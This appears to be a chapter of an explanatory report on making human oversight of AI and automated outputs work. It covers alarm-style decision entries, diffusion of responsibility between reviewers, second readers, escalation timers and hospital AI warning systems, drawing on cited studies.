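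### Hospitals and on-call engineers

Hospitals do something similar for critical test results, which are so abnormal that the patient may be in immediate danger. They typically decide in advance who must report such a result, to whom and how quickly. For example, a laboratory technician who finds a dangerously high potassium level might have to phone the treating doctor within a fixed number of minutes.

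These rules mainly govern the report and leave the treatment to the doctor. A hospital can therefore meet its reporting deadline while the patient still waits for treatment, whereas an operator meets the tank alarm's deadline only by closing the valve. An AI output that needs a decision should have a deadline for the decision as well as one for opening the message.

Software companies keep engineers on call to fix failures at any hour. Many follow the rule that every page (an urgent message that may wake the engineer) must require action. Anything that can wait goes into a queue for the next working day. The rule doesn't specify the action or the deadline, so it is less complete than an alarm entry, but it is a quick first test of whether an output should interrupt anyone.

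### A template for AI oversight

The template that Gaube and colleagues developed from the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar applies this kind of planning to AI. The first part describes the task, the AI system and its known weaknesses, the people who use it, and the organisation's rules. The second covers oversight, including its purpose, the tools that support it, the overseers' authority and duties, and how they report problems. The last sets out what overseers monitor and how often, and how they assess risk, decide and intervene. An organisation can fill in the oversight parts separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

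Working in sub-teams, the authors completed the template for the four trial cases, which included hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, the AI uses recorded interviews to score each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager checks whether each applicant's score is adequate, a technician monitors the system's overall performance, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems are unfair.

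Filling in the template revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility (each person doing less because others can also act) between two overseers. The paper doesn't specify which two of the three roles, but the completed entry shows how it could happen. Both the technician and the compliance officers may stop the AI, and each is supposed to warn the other. All the overseers decide according to their training, duties and discretion. If the scores for one group of applicants fell, the technician could warn compliance and wait, while compliance assumed that the technician would stop the system if the problem were serious. The air traffic entry also lists unclear responsibilities between a controller and their supervisor as a risk.

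The template revealed the problem, but while it has fields for decision thresholds and escalation procedures, it has none specifically for a deputy, a deadline or what happens if nobody responds. Users may add fields, and these three are worth adding for any output that requires a decision. In the hiring case, the entry could require the technician to suspend scoring within one working day if a fairness measure goes out of bounds, and give the same duty to a named compliance role if the technician hasn't acted by then.

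### A worked entry for a benefit claim

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use AI to find people who earn more than they have declared. The system compares each claim with the employer's weekly pay records and flags possible mismatches. This example and all its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry for "possible undeclared earnings" |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Recorded pay exceeds declared pay by at least £50 in two of the past eight weeks, and the model's score is 0.80 or higher, using the model version and settings that the agency tested |
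| Consequence of ignoring a correct flag | Overpayments continue at about £60 a week, and the claimant may have to repay them |
| Recipient | The duty earnings officer at the office that handles the claim |
| Deputy | The duty team leader, who takes over if the officer has not opened the flag within two working days |
| Permitted actions | Close the flag, ask the claimant or employer for evidence, correct the payment after hearing from the claimant, or refer the case to an investigator with written reasons |
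| Forbidden actions | Stop payment or record fraud because of the flag alone |
| Deadline | Decide within 10 working days, or 20 if the officer has asked for evidence |
| Default if staff don't respond | Payment continues, the flag expires, and the system's owner sees it in a monthly count of undecided cases |
| Default if the claimant doesn't respond | The officer tries a second way of reaching them and does not treat silence as evidence of fraud |
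| Evidence to record | The original flag, score and pay records, what the officer checked, the decision, the reason and the time |
| Who learns of a cancellation | Everyone who received the flag, and any claimant, employer or investigator whom staff contacted about it |

The trigger needs more detail than a score threshold. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and output format. A hypothetical rule that sends an answer to a human if its score is below 0.99 would have sent between 0.9 and 41.0 percent of answers for review, depending on the version, although all eight versions were 68 to 70 percent accurate.

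Part of the gap may come from how the experiment extracted the score. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the program could pick up a probability that appeared before the final answer. An agency could make the same mistake without noticing, so its entry should specify the exact model, settings and method of calculating the score. Yorke also ran one version five times unchanged, and 5.4 percent of the questions got a different label at least once. An officer who reruns the system later may not see the original result, so the agency has to save the flag itself.

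The recipient is a role rather than a named person because people go on holiday and change jobs. The list of forbidden actions matters as much as the list of permitted ones. Here it rules out automatic fraud findings like Michigan's. The trigger uses weekly pay to avoid the errors caused by averaging wages.

The ten-day deadline is based on how much a delay would add to the overpayment. If a flag is correct, two weeks of delay add about £120, which the agency may accept to allow time for a proper check. If the mismatch were £600 a week, the agency might set a much shorter deadline and would need enough officers to meet it. The cancellation field is there because of what happened at Kenwood. An employer who has heard that the agency suspects a worker of hiding pay also needs to hear if that suspicion was wrong.

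### What happens if nobody responds

Every entry needs a final default for when nobody decides, which either lets the output take effect or blocks it. Passing a case up the hierarchy only postpones the need for this default, because a deputy can miss a flag just as the first recipient did.

Kenwood's written procedure used the blocking default, while Michigan's system counted a claimant's silence as fraud. The choice between these defaults depends on how often unanswered flags are correct and how serious each kind of mistake is.

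Suppose staff leave 100 flags undecided, and 40 of them are correct. If payments stop by default, 60 people wrongly lose their benefit. At £200 a week for the three weeks it takes to restore payment, that is £600 each, or £36,000 in total. If payments continue by default, the agency overpays the other 40 people by £60 a week until a routine review eight weeks later. That is £480 each, or £19,200 in total, so continuing payments is the cheaper default here.

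More generally, let p be the share of unanswered flags that are correct, W the cost of acting on a wrong flag and M the cost of ignoring a correct one. Blocking costs less when:

(1 − p) × W > p × M, which is the same as p < W ÷ (W + M)

With these figures, the agency should stop payments on unanswered flags only if more than 56 percent of those flags are correct (600 ÷ 1,080). That threshold is probably too low, because the calculation gives a pound lost by the agency the same weight as a pound lost by someone who may need it for rent. The agency can also often recover an overpayment, while a family can't easily undo an eviction. If the agency counts each claimant's loss double, the threshold rises to 71 percent. Michigan's computer-only findings had an 85 percent reversal rate and would have fallen far below either threshold.

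By the same formula, it can be better to let the output take effect automatically. Some alarms on offshore platforms also trigger an automatic shutdown, and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate treats disabling part of this shutdown system as potentially dangerous. A needless shutdown loses some production, but missing a necessary one could kill people. If a missed shutdown would be 99 times as harmful as a needless one, it makes sense to shut down automatically even when only 2 percent of the signals are right. A milder example is a bank holding a suspicious payment for a few hours, which is usually tolerable if the customer learns of the hold at once and can get it lifted quickly.

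Both defaults can also hide a shortage of staff. If silence blocks the output and half the officers leave, more flags expire and the system gradually stops having any effect. In child protection, an expired flag could mean that nobody visits a child in danger, so the worked entry includes a monthly count of undecided cases. If silence lets the output take effect, the work appears to get done however few people check it, and an agency that collects money from unchecked findings has little financial reason to hire more reviewers. I would be wary of that default wherever the organisation gains when its staff don't respond, even if the formula narrowly supports it.

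### The paperwork objection

Another form will not help if people sign it and then leave it in a folder. Baltimore County's school district says it had a written protocol, but this did not prevent the confusion at Kenwood. Official rules have a similar weakness. Yorke analysed 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they expect testing and human oversight but leave many measures and thresholds to the organisations involved. Yorke also warns that having such requirements does not show that the checks work.

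An entry is much more useful when it controls the software. Process plants keep the results of rationalisation in a master alarm database, and ISA's technical report has a chapter on altering the alarm system to match the database. A benefits agency could likewise use the recipient field to route each flag, the deadline to start a timer, and the cancellation field to send the notices. If an officer's screen has no button for stopping payment on an unchecked flag, the officer does not have to remember the rule against doing so.

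Software can't tell whether an officer's written reason is sincere, but the agency can use its records to decide which reasons to check. The Norwegian guidance recommends measuring how long operators take to accept alarms, because times that are too long or too short suggest they are not using the system as intended. If checking pay records takes ten minutes and an officer closes most flags in twenty seconds, the agency should find out why. It could also send a harmless test flag late on a Friday to see whether the deputy takes over on time.

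Entries go out of date as well. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that any alarm system deteriorates without continued management, and that at existing plants it is often unclear why an alarm exists. New plants lack operating experience, so ISA advises that some of their alarms may need a second review once they have it. An agency should expect to revise its first entry after a few months of real flags, and again whenever it changes the model.

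All this takes time, and the benefits are uncertain. Yorke proposes a short record of an AI system's intended use, tests, review rule and responsible assessor, but has not tested whether it helps. Whether the Dagstuhl template helps is also untested. A long form for every minor output would be hard to justify on this evidence. The IChemE Safety Centre accepts a less demanding approach at existing plants, where a team can start with the "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. An organisation with dozens of AI outputs could start with the most frequent ones and those that can cause someone to lose money, liberty or medical care.

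The team should also expect to remove some outputs. In *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, Rockwell Automation, which sells industrial control systems, describes the goal of rationalisation as the minimum set of alarms that keeps a process safe and running normally. A team that completes forty entries and finds a good reason to keep all forty outputs has probably filled in the forms without seriously questioning whether each output is needed.

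## One recipient or several

The benefits agency's worked entry sends each flag to one officer and brings in a deputy only if that officer hasn't opened it in time. People may work differently when they know somebody else has the same task. At a group of American clinics for veterans, alerts about abnormal scans went unopened more often when two clinicians received them than when only one did. This is a reason not to send every flag to both people at once, even though either could catch what the other missed.

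### Critical scans at a veterans' hospital

*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) covers a Veterans Affairs medical center in Houston and its five satellite clinics from November 2007 to June 2008. Radiologists, not AI, marked 1,196 of 123,638 imaging tests, just under 1 percent, as abnormal enough to need action. Each mark sent an alert to a window that clinicians saw whenever they logged on. The alert disappeared when a recipient opened it, or after two weeks.

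The researchers counted an alert as opened if any recipient had clicked on it. A reviewer who didn't know which alerts had been opened then searched the patients' records for a response within four weeks, such as a further test or a call to the patient. If the records showed no response, the researchers usually phoned the clinician.

After two weeks, 217 alerts (18.1 percent) were still unopened. After four weeks, 92 (7.7 percent) had not led to timely follow-up. Within nine months, 26 of those 92 had led to a new diagnosis, including 11 diagnoses of cancer.

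Clinicians missed timely follow-up for 7.3 percent of the alerts they opened and 9.7 percent of those they didn't, a difference that was not significant. They had opened 71 of the 92 alerts that they failed to follow up in time. Clinicians still followed up most of the unopened alerts, sometimes because they had read the full report or taken a call from the radiologist. An acknowledgement, which records that someone has opened an output, was therefore a poor guide to whether the patient got care.

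About half of the alerts went to two people. If a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in ordered the test, the system also alerted the patient's regular doctor as a safeguard.

| | One recipient (589 alerts) | Two recipients (607 alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| Unopened by anyone after two weeks | 71 (12%) | 146 (24%) |
| No timely follow-up after four weeks | 39 (6.6%) | 53 (8.7%) |

Singh and colleagues adjusted these figures for other differences between the alerts, such as who had ordered the test. After adjustment, alerts sent to two recipients had about twice the odds of going unopened (odds ratio 2.02) and of missing follow-up (1.99). Odds are the number of cases in which something happens divided by the number in which it doesn't, so doubling the odds of a rare event roughly doubles its risk.

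When the researchers phoned about missing follow-up, seven clinicians volunteered that somebody else was responsible. They suggest that the regular doctor and the ordering clinician may each have assumed the other was dealing with the result. This would be diffusion of responsibility, but seven remarks are weak evidence of how hundreds of clinicians thought.

#### How far the study supports the explanation

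The study was observational. The hospital sent a second alert when someone other than the patient's regular doctor had ordered the test, so these patients already had their care split between clinicians. Their results might have been easier to lose even with a single alert.

Trainees complicate the comparison. They left 49 percent of their alerts unopened, probably in part because they worked in the clinic at most one day every two weeks. If every trainee's test triggered a second alert, as the hospital's rule specified, removing those tests leaves 52 of 415 alerts unopened in the two-recipient group, or 12.5 percent, which is almost the same as with one recipient. The paper's model still showed a doubling after accounting for trainees, but the paper does not report that model in full, so a reader cannot reconcile the two results.

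The difference in follow-up was statistically significant only after adjustment. The raw difference, 6.6 versus 8.7 percent, could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.17), and the plausible range for the adjusted odds ratio ran from 1.06, almost no effect, to about 3.5. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a second alert protects patients, but weaker reason to think that it harms them.

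Follow-up was missed much less often when the radiologist also phoned. Among patients not admitted to the hospital, it was missing for 3 of 206 alerts when the radiologist also spoke to a clinician, and for 84 of 745 when the alert was the only message (adjusted odds ratio 0.12). This may be partly because a call reaches one particular person, who can't easily assume that someone else is handling the alert. But the authors think that radiologists phoned only about emergencies, which clinicians would probably have treated quickly anyway.

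### The arithmetic of a second person

The case for sending an output to several people rests on a short formula. If each of *n* recipients acts on a share *a* of the outputs that need action, and they do so independently, then:

share missed by everyone = (1 − a)ⁿ

One person who acts 90 percent of the time misses 10 percent of cases. If two such people's misses are independent, both miss the same case only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if each relies on the other and acts only 60 percent of the time, both miss 16 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.4), which is more than the 10 percent that one person working alone would miss.

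The break-even point is a catch rate of about 68 percent each, so two people can both become a good deal less careful and still miss fewer cases than one. If each catches 75 percent, for example, together they miss about 6 percent.

The formula also holds only if the two people's misses are independent. Suppose one person misses 10 percent of cases, and half of those are so misleading that anyone would miss them. A second person can't help with that half, which is 5 percent of all cases, but would catch nearly all the rest. The pair would then miss about 5.3 percent of cases instead of the 1 percent the formula gives. Two reviewers who rely on the same wrong record, or read the same persuasive AI explanation, are in this position.

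In Houston, single recipients left 12 percent of alerts unopened. Two independent recipients with the same habits would both have missed only 1.4 percent, but the actual figure was 24 percent. To reach that figure, two equally diligent, independent recipients would each have had to leave about half of their alerts unopened. Diffusion of responsibility can produce this result, but so can absence, since also alerting a trainee who won't be back for two weeks adds almost nothing to the chance that someone opens the alert. Researchers need experiments to find out whether merely knowing that someone else received the alert changes behaviour.

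### The experiments on diffusion of responsibility

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested whether people are slower to help when they think others could help too. Each student sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion over an intercom. All the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures, and later he began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing.

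The main comparison involved 52 women. The experimenters varied how many other people each of them believed could hear the seizure.

| Other witnesses, as the student believed | Reported it before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané concluded that they were still struggling to decide whether to help, rather than having decided against it.

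The victim needs at least one person to help. The researchers estimated the chance of this with the same arithmetic as above, for imaginary groups of people who behaved like their subjects. By the time the voice cut out, the chance that at least one person had helped was 85 percent with one witness, 86 percent with two and 84 percent with five. The extra witnesses almost exactly made up for each person's reluctance, but they delayed help. After 45 seconds, a lone witness would have helped in about half of cases, while nobody in a group of five would have helped yet.

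Later research supports the effect on individuals but shows its limits. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest amount. The reduction was smaller when people saw the situation as dangerous and when the bystanders were not strangers.

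Evidence from real public conflicts looks more encouraging still. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. On average, fewer than four of the roughly 16 people present intervened, but at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9 percent of cases. Help was more likely when more bystanders were present.

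An alert in an inbox is more like an emergency heard over an intercom than a fight seen in the street. People watching a fight can see whether anyone has stepped in, and can join or take over if the attempt fails. A doctor who gets a copy of an abnormal scan usually can't see whether a colleague is dealing with it, and the alert is less obviously an emergency than a fight. A shared screen that shows who has taken the case would remove some of this uncertainty, but only if people believe that the person named is really working on it.

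### Two people monitoring a machine

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) examines the same problem in a task closer to AI oversight. In the experiment, 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant and, among other tasks, monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings, such as temperature and pressure. Some worked alone, while others believed that they shared the monitoring with the person next to them and that only the team's result would count.

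People working alone fully checked an average of 112 out of 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. Both partners' checks combined covered 125 diagnoses, slightly more than one person working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. If both partners had worked independently and as hard as the people who were alone, they would have covered about 137. Reduced effort therefore eliminated roughly half of the expected gain.

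The experiment was small, so it can't rule out a real benefit from the second person. Because the automation never failed, the results also measure only checking, not the detection of errors. According to Cymek and colleagues, a 2007 study by Domeinski and colleagues had already found that people checked less and missed more failures when they shared the task. But participants who worked alone did so well in that study that pairs had little room to do better.

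*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments in which changing how people expected to be judged largely solved the problem. Participants who shared the task and expected to be judged only as a team found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. An organisation that uses two reviewers should therefore record what each of them finds, and tell them in advance that it will.

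A person may also share the task with a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards with defects supposedly marked by a robot but actually marked by the researchers. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures but left out five defects in the last 80. People given marked boards found 3.3 of these five on average, while people working alone found 4.2.

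Both groups searched almost all of each board and took about the same time, so the researchers suspect that people working with the robot looked but paid less attention. If so, a manager who monitors only how long reviewers spend on each case would not notice the problem. The evidence is tentative because the difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the robot could only make people worse.

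If the human sees the AI's answer first, the AI and the human are not independent checkers, and multiplying their error rates will make the combination look safer than it is.

### The case for two people

#### Double reading of mammograms

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read the same images because cancers are rare, at about three to five in every 1,000 cases, and people often miss things they seldom find. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this arrangement with 60 participants who searched 320 simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. About a third worked alone. The rest believed they were the first or second reader in a pair, and did not see what their partner had marked.

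This time, the pairs showed no sign of reduced effort. They found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for people working alone and the 64 percent that the formula predicts for two independent people of the same ability. Pairs also raised a few more false alarms, averaging 3.0 per pair across all 320 images, compared with 1.6 per person working alone.

In another experiment, the second reader could see the first reader's marks. Second readers spent less time searching and raised fewer false alarms than first readers, but found about as many targets. Pairs still found more targets than individuals did. A second reader therefore doesn't always need to be strictly independent to be useful, though readers are more likely to reduce their effort without independence.

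The participants were not radiologists, and a tenth of the images contained a target, far more than in real screening. Cymek describes the evidence from mammography as mixed. Some studies found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, at least one found no difference, and another concluded that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. A study that directly compared hiding the first reader's result with showing it found that hiding it led to marginally more detected cancers and slightly more false alarms.

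#### Separate checks of medicines

Hospitals also ask a second nurse or doctor to check the dose of some medicines. Suppose a doctor prescribes 0.5 milligrams per kilogram for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The correct dose is 10 milligrams, but the first nurse misplaces the decimal point and gets 100. If the second nurse hears "I make it 100, do you agree?", they may just agree. If they work out the dose before hearing the first answer, they will probably get 10, and both nurses will have to check again because their answers differ.

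A separate calculation would not help if the child's weight were wrong in the chart, because both nurses would use the same figure. The second nurse would have to weigh the child again or at least notice that the weight was implausible. Requiring two signatures also does not prevent the problems found in interview studies that Cymek cites: double checks can weaken each person's sense of responsibility, staff skip them when short of time, and people tend to defer to a senior colleague.

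#### Confirming a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera with a database of wanted people. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate. A false match in those fields could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

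In this case both people must agree before anything happens, whereas in the mammogram experiment only one reader had to find the target. The choice between these rules determines which kind of mistake becomes rarer. Suppose each reviewer independently misses 10 percent of genuine cases and wrongly accepts 10 percent of false ones.

| Rule | Genuine cases missed | False cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
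| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Act if either reviewer says yes | 1% | 19% |
| Act only if both say yes | 19% | 1% |

Requiring both recipients to agree makes sense when a false match could send armed police to the wrong person, but less so when looking for a missing child, where checking the wrong child does little harm and missing a match could be disastrous. A screening programme that recalled women only if both readers saw a problem would miss more cancers than one with a single reader.

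The low rate of false matches in the last row also depends on the reviewers deciding separately. If the second reviewer sees that a colleague has confirmed the match and simply agrees, false matches get through 10 percent of the time, the same as with one reviewer. An organisation using this rule should hide the first decision until the second reviewer has recorded their own.

### What the second person should do

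A second recipient is most useful as an independent check on a judgement that one person could easily get wrong. The organisation should give both reviewers the original evidence, let them decide without seeing each other's answers, and record each decision. It also needs to decide beforehand how to resolve disagreements. Without a rule, the more senior person is likely to win, and the junior one may stop raising doubts.

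If the work needs two people for other reasons, giving them separate tasks is better than sending both the same message. After an abnormal chest scan, for instance, the specialist who ordered it could arrange the next test while the regular doctor tells the patient. Each then knows nobody else will do their part. But dividing the work provides no backup. If each independently does their part 90 percent of the time, both parts get done only 81 percent of the time.

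One person therefore has to see the whole case through. Others can do some of the work, but only that person may close the case, and only once the action is on record. In the Houston clinics, an alert disappeared as soon as one recipient opened it, even if that person assumed the other would act. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that every institution publish a policy on whether the ordering clinician or the regular doctor must act, and that alerts stay on the screen until a clinician has signed them and stated what they did. They did not test these changes. Because a clinician could sign without doing anything, they also propose tracking the actual response.

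The benefits agency's entry already makes one officer responsible for each flag. If the agency wants a second opinion before it refers someone to a fraud investigator, another officer can review the pay records without seeing the first officer's conclusion. Doing this for every flag would double review time, so the agency could keep it for decisions that might seriously harm a claimant.

An agency should also check whether the second opinion is worth the cost. If the second officer agrees with the first in 500 cases out of 500, the first may be excellent, or the second may not be checking the cases. Airport security tests its screeners with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and supervisors can see who finds them. An agency could similarly add an occasional invented case with a known error and record which officer catches it.

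## Getting the output to someone on duty

Making one person responsible for an output helps only if that person is at work when it arrives. People go on leave, change shifts and quit, but software keeps sending messages to whoever is listed in its settings. A reliable delivery system has to identify the person on duty, detect when they don't respond, and pass the output to someone else in time. Several American hospitals use arrangements like this for AI warnings. Two report fewer deaths, but their studies can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the people and training that came with it.

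### From a role to a confirmed action

In a hypothetical example, an AI system warns at 2:00 am that a patient on a hospital ward may soon get much worse. The hospital wants a nurse at the bedside within 30 minutes.

1. **Address a role.** The warning goes to "rapid-response nurse, east wing" and not to a named person. Rapid-response teams look after ward patients who suddenly deteriorate.
2. **Find the person on shift.** The software looks up who has that role tonight. The rota has to include last-minute swaps, or the warning will go to somebody asleep at home.
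3. **Ask for an acknowledgement.** The nurse taps a button to accept the warning. This shows that she has it, but not that she has gone to the patient.
4. **Start a timer.** She has five minutes to accept. The timer starts when the software sends the warning, because a timer that started on opening would never run for an unopened message.
5. **Pass it to a deputy.** If she hasn't accepted by 2:05, the warning goes to a deputy, who also has five minutes. The software tells both nurses who now has the case.
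6. **Confirm the action.** A second timer runs until somebody records a bedside assessment. If there is no record by 2:25, the software alerts the nurse in charge.
7. **Send any cancellation to everyone.** If the warning came from a mislabelled blood test, everyone who received it gets the cancellation and has to acknowledge it. At Kenwood, the principal received a cancellation but overlooked it.

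The timers have to fit within the time available:

first timer + deputy's timer + time needed to act ≤ time available

If reaching and assessing the patient takes 15 minutes, the total is 25 minutes and the plan works. With two ten-minute timers, the total would be 35 minutes, so a deputy could accept on time, go straight to the bedside and still be late.

A very short timer can also cause problems, because it sends the deputy many warnings that the first nurse would soon have accepted. If nurses accept 70 percent of warnings within two minutes and 95 percent within five, a two-minute timer sends the deputy 30 of every 100 warnings, while a five-minute timer sends 5. A deputy who keeps getting these extra warnings may start to assume that the first nurse is already on her way.

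A network failure or an outdated rota could stop both nurses from getting the message, so the second attempt should use another channel where possible, such as a phone call to the ward.

There is little direct evidence on escalation. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised American trial by Meyer and colleagues, with a sample of 733, on delayed follow-up of possible cancers. In the intervention group, the primary care clinician got emails and then up to three phone calls, after which the clinical director was told. The review describes this approach as useful but not fail-safe, and mentions case coordinators as a further backup. The trial supports escalation in general, but it concerned outpatients, so it doesn't show how many minutes a hospital should allow in an emergency.

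### Clinicians on leave and overloaded stand-ins

The US veterans' health system has sent test results electronically for many years, and its investigations show that diagnoses can be delayed when nobody plans for staff absences. In *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020) analysed 88 investigations that local teams submitted between 2013 and mid-2018. Each concerned a delayed diagnosis in which health software played a part. In 55 cases the delayed diagnosis was cancer. Where the researchers could calculate the delay, the median was six months.

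In 34 investigations, the software had sent a notification but nobody had acted on it. Inadequate cover for absent staff contributed to 18 cases, and unclear responsibility for follow-up contributed to 11. The categories overlap, so one case may count in all three.

One clinic sent biopsy results to a clinician on maternity leave, and nobody else received them. Another sent scan results to a trainee whose placement had ended. Naming a deputy would have helped in both cases, but deputies can also miss results. One covering clinician got more than 200 notifications in a day and overlooked an abnormal result among them.

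Forwarding an absent colleague's whole inbox can easily produce such a day. Powell and colleagues mention another clinician who received over 100 notifications daily. If two clinicians with inboxes that full covered for each other, whoever was at work would receive more than 200 a day. A clinic could instead forward only the results that need a decision during the absence and leave the rest until the clinician returns. It could also require staff to name a deputy before they go on leave, and close a departing trainee's inbox only after another clinician has accepted the outstanding results.

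These investigations can't show how often such failures occur, because local teams investigated only problems that somebody had noticed and reported. A much older survey gives a rough idea. Wahls and Cram (2007), in *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, surveyed 198 primary care clinicians in the veterans' system in the American Midwest, and 106 replied. Of those, 37 percent said they had seen at least one patient with a missed abnormal result in the previous two weeks.

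Clinicians who had recently encountered the problem may have been more likely to reply, which would make the figure too high. On the other hand, the survey left out missed results that nobody had yet discovered. When asked what would help, clinicians gave the best average rating to a standard way of handing over results when a colleague is away or leaves. They rated a convenient way to send patients their results by letter almost as well.

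### Positive cancer screens that never reached a doctor

Even when the right clinician is at work, the software may send the output to somebody else. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* (Singh, Wilson and colleagues, 2009) reports such a fault at the veterans' medical center in Houston. It affected the results of a test for hidden blood in stool, which can be an early sign of bowel cancer. Patients with a positive result usually need a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, but the team had earlier found that 40 percent of the alerts about positive results had no documented response after two weeks.

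Patients took a test card home, and many never returned it, so the laboratory entered an order only when a card came back. If the card didn't name the clinician who had requested the test, laboratory staff entered the name of a laboratory colleague. The software was supposed to alert the patient's primary care clinician as well, but because of a wrong setting, it alerted only the laboratory worker, who didn't know the clinician had heard nothing.

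This happened to 117 of the 360 alerts the researchers reviewed before the repair. The hospital corrected the software on 28 November 2008. The table gives the share of alerts without a response within 30 days. Its last row combines the other two.

| Type of alert | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory worker listed as having ordered the test | 29.9% of 117 | 5.4% of 55 |
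| Other alerts | 4.5% of 243 | 6.6% of 75 |
| All alerts | About 13% of 360 | About 6% of 130 |

The fall from 29.9 to 5.4 percent applies only to the misdirected alerts. Across all alerts, missing follow-up roughly halved. The other alerts make this before-and-after study more convincing than most. If follow-up had improved because clinicians knew researchers were watching, it should have improved for those alerts too, and it didn't. The improvement also began as soon as the hospital fixed the setting and lasted for the remaining four months of the study.

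None of the patients in the study had a delayed cancer diagnosis. But the researchers could not find out when or how the wrong setting arose, so nobody knows how many earlier results had failed to reach their intended recipients.

Acknowledgements alone would not have revealed the fault, because the laboratory worker could open every alert on time. The hospital needed to check whether each positive result had reached someone who could arrange a colonoscopy. A clerk or a simple program could do this daily by comparing the laboratory's list of positive results with the alerts that primary care clinicians had received.

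### Who gets an AI warning first

Four American programmes use AI to warn of patient deterioration in general or of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs. They differ in who gets the warning first.

| System | First recipient | What that person does | Type of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor, Kaiser Permanente | A nurse working remotely | Reviews the record and contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse | Staggered introduction at 19 hospitals, not randomised |
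| Sepsis Watch, Duke | A rapid-response nurse | Phones the emergency doctor | Before-and-after study planned, no outcomes in the 2020 paper |
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | The treating clinician | Confirms or dismisses suspected sepsis | Comparison by clinicians' response, not randomised |
| COMPOSER, UC San Diego | An emergency nurse | Decides whether to notify the doctor | Before-and-after, not randomised |

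#### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Every hour, Kaiser's system estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. It issues a warning when the risk reaches 8 percent. Hospital staff don't see the warnings directly, because Kaiser wanted to spare them too many alerts. A specially trained remote nurse reviews the patient's record and contacts the rapid-response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor may start a rescue plan, ask for urgent palliative care, or do both. The remote nurse then follows the patient to make sure staff complete the agreed steps.

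In hospitals using the system, rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients, so they were free to respond. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 15,487 hospital stays with warnings to 28,462 that would have triggered one if the hospital had already been using the system. Within 30 days of the real or hypothetical warning, 15.8 percent of the first group died, compared with 20.4 percent of the second. After adjustment for severity of illness, trends over time and other differences, the risk of death was 16 percent lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar, Liu and colleagues estimate that the system prevented about 520 deaths a year, with a plausible range of 209 to 831.

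The hospitals adopted the system one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Only the first three started in a random order. Geography and the availability of implementation teams determined the order of the other 16, so this was not a randomised trial.

Escobar and colleagues found no clear change in the care patients received. Measurements of vital signs and treatments were similar in both groups, although fewer patients with warnings died without a referral to palliative care. They therefore can't rule out that a broader change in the hospitals' culture saved the lives. But they also couldn't identify exactly when clinicians acted after a warning. Warnings are meant to make people act sooner, so the study may have missed the most important change.

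The model flagged only about half of the cases in which a patient deteriorated, so ward staff still had to look out for the others. Cost is another limit. Kaiser could share its remote nurses among 21 hospitals, which many smaller organisations could not do.

#### A nurse with a tablet at Duke

Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department on 5 November 2018. A rapid-response nurse has a tablet listing patients who meet the criteria for sepsis (about 14 a day on average) and others whom the model rates as high-risk (about 7 a day). The nurse phones the emergency doctor about each patient. A patient goes on the treatment list only after the doctor has independently reviewed the case. The nurse can then see which of the treatments due within three and six hours are complete.

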